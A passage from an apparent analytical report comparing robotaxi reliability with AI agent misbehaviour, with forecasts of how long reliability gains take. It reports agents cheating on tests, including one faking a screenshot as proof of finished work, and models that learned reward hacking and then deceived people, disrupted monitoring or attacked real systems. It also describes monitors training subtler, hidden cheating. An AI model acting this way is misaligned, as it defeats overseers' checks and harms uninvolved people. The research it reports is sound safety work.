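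These rates can't be compared, because some count attempts and others count successes. They also mix serious and harmless behaviour. Looking up a known fix spoils a test of a programmer's skill, but a customer who only wanted the bug gone might be pleased. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes a less ambiguous case from METR's files, in which an agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as evidence that it had finished.

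Whether gaming grows with capability is as unsettled here as it was for simulated cars. Rogero reports that Cursor found more gaming in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models, while SpecBench found the opposite. But the objection assumed that skill removes most failures, and it has not removed this one. Agents that can do weeks of a programmer's work still cheat so often that METR has to check their best results by hand.

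### When cheating spreads

A simulated car that learned to sit through green lights did nothing worse as a result, but language models may be different. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. According to Rogero, the model became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although it didn't need to do any of this to pass the tasks. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex work.

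Other researchers have since looked for the same effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report a partial version of it outside a company's own training system. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew it could cheat. In their simulated security tests, the model never made an unauthorized attack before this training, but afterwards it did so to get a better score. It seemed well behaved when no obvious grader was present, and ordinary alignment tests showed little sign of a problem.

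Qi and colleagues chose the flawed environments on purpose, so their experiment shows what heavy reward hacking can do to a model, not how often normal training has that effect. Even so, driving has no parallel to this result, because a planner's loophole is specific to one reward and one kind of road, while a language model seems able to learn something more general from a loophole, such as that scores matter more than instructions.

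The best-known remedy, inoculation prompting, fits that explanation. Developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the scorer, so that doing so is no longer disobedience. Rogero calls this one of the more successful methods, but notes that it has gaps and that researchers don't understand well why it works.

### Harm to people outside the test

The cases closest to driving are those in which an agent harmed someone uninvolved in its task. In July 2026, a model acted against a real software project during a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with some safety filters off and a live internet connection. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this as sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

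Anthropic (2026) examined four other incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during security exercises. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic describes one fault it found as recklessness, a willingness to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

Judged by the three questions used for cars, these incidents look more like side effects than gaming. The designers had set the goal of finding the hidden piece of data, and that goal included no penalty for damaging a stranger's system. Unfamiliar conditions also played a part, because Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. But unfamiliarity does not excuse all of the behavior. When researchers replayed the worst incident with clearer hints that the systems were real,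 the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence left no doubt.

Anthropic also thinks that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. Cutting them off is like keeping a robotaxi off the freeway, and both protections fail as soon as the system is somewhere nobody meant it to be.

### Feedback, speed and the law

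A second objection is that automated driving is supervised too closely to tell us much about other AI systems. A crash is visible at once and usually leaves a police report. Companies add cities one at a time, and a regulator can order their cars off the road. A language model, by contrast, may give millions of people a wrong answer that nobody notices, its developer may replace it within months, and no agency inspects each failure.

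If carefully supervised cars drove into closed lanes again even after a repair, systems with looser supervision should do worse, so the driving record gives a lower bound on the trouble to expect from them. Feedback on rare events is also slower than the objection assumes, since even Waymo's whole fleet needs weeks to test a repair.

People can check much office work before anyone uses it, but a car has to act immediately. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano noted that software engineers write tests and do not have to make a long run of snap judgements. If an agent writes faulty code, a test can catch it before it hurts anyone.

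How much an automatic test helps depends on whether the agent can game it. In METR's RE-Bench results, the agents cheated most where they could see exactly how the scorer worked. A simple test is a good safeguard against honest mistakes but a much weaker one against a system that has learned to look for ways around it.

Supervision can even make gaming harder to see. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of crude cheating but only 10 per cent of subtle cheating, and developers penalize the model whenever it is caught. Training then favors subtle cheating, which escapes the penalty nine times in ten. METR warns that this kind of training may teach a model to hide what it does, and suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then closing them in the scoring software. Robotaxi software has no such incentive to hide failures unless developers train it on whether regulators notice them. In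 driving, people, not software, have controlled how failures were disclosed, as Cruise's managers did in 2023.

### How long do the last few nines take?

Driving has also become a standard example in arguments about how soon AI will transform other work. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022, gave the best-known version in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had taken a faultless ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the technology was nearly ready. He described the progress that followed as a "march of nines", in which going from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability takes as much work as going from 90 to 99. His team at Tesla added two or three nines in five years.

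A short demonstration can be misleading. If a car makes a serious mistake every 100 miles, a ten-mile demonstration will go perfectly about nine times in ten. Patel puts human drivers at one mistake per 400,000 miles, so the car would have to become 4,000 times better to match them. That is 3.6 nines, where each nine is a tenfold reduction in mistakes. At Tesla's pace of 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine, it would take roughly six to nine years.

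Karpathy expects the same of serious software, where one security flaw can expose the personal data of millions. Patel questioned the comparison, arguing that much of the time spent on cars went into basic perception and common sense, which new AI models already have. Moving a model to a new job might therefore be more like taking a finished robotaxi to a new city. He added that copying a model costs far less than building another robotaxi. Karpathy was not convinced that models already have the common sense they need, because language models still have many gaps, but he agreed that software should spread much faster than anything physical.

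Christiano drew a milder lesson from his mistaken forecast about self-driving cars. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that people would be able to hail them in ten US cities by July 2023, and he lost. In hindsight he thought he should have given it 30 to 40 per cent, and that 10 per cent would have been about as unreasonable as his original 60. He had underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough". But he also thought that avoiding every mistake matters more in driving than in most jobs, so he warned against assuming that reliability will delay other kinds of automation as much.

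In a comment under the post, he gave a new median of two and a half years, or about January 2026, for ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced in February that four new cities had brought its service to ten metropolitan areas. That is very close to his date, though the service only loosely matches his forecast. Waymo let in only selected riders at first, and Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) reports that the new Texas zones covered only 25 to 60 square miles each. Some of the original bets had required cars that could handle more than half of a city's commutes, which cars limited to zones of that size probably can't.

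Since then the service has kept growing. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities in September, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts that month's driverless rides in California at about 357,000 a week. Karpathy called the deployments minimal in 2025, which is no longer fair. The complaint that they were unprofitable is harder to dismiss, because Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. The freeway ban also shows that the service's reliability still falls short.

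Robotaxi growth therefore weakens the view that self-driving cars will never arrive. Robotaxis reached Christiano's threshold of ten cities about ten years after the first bets, instead of seven and a half. People planning around AI can take much less comfort from a forecast that is late by a third than from one that is wrong altogether. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Andrej Karpathy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly replies that even a ten-year wait for transformative AI would not be much time.

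Other kinds of AI have progressed faster than the car analogy suggests. In its *Progress Report*, METR finds that agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as the results are easy to check. They do much worse at strategic judgement. This fits Christiano's view that software would not be held back as driving was. In 2023 he gave a 30 per cent chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. Given what agents can do in 2026, that estimate looks too low, if anything, though completing projects that a test can confirm is still far from doing everything an expert does.

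The march of nines may be a better guide to when people can trust these agents than to when the agents will become capable. If agents cheat in 16 per cent of their apparent successes on long tasks and an employer wants no more than one in a thousand, the rate has to fall by a factor of 160, or 2.2 nines. At Tesla's pace that would take roughly four to five and a half years, though there is no strong reason to expect the same pace. In a simulated replay of its worst incident, Anthropic found that newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, down from about 80 per cent for the model involved. That is quick progress for a single generation of models, but it is less than half a nine.
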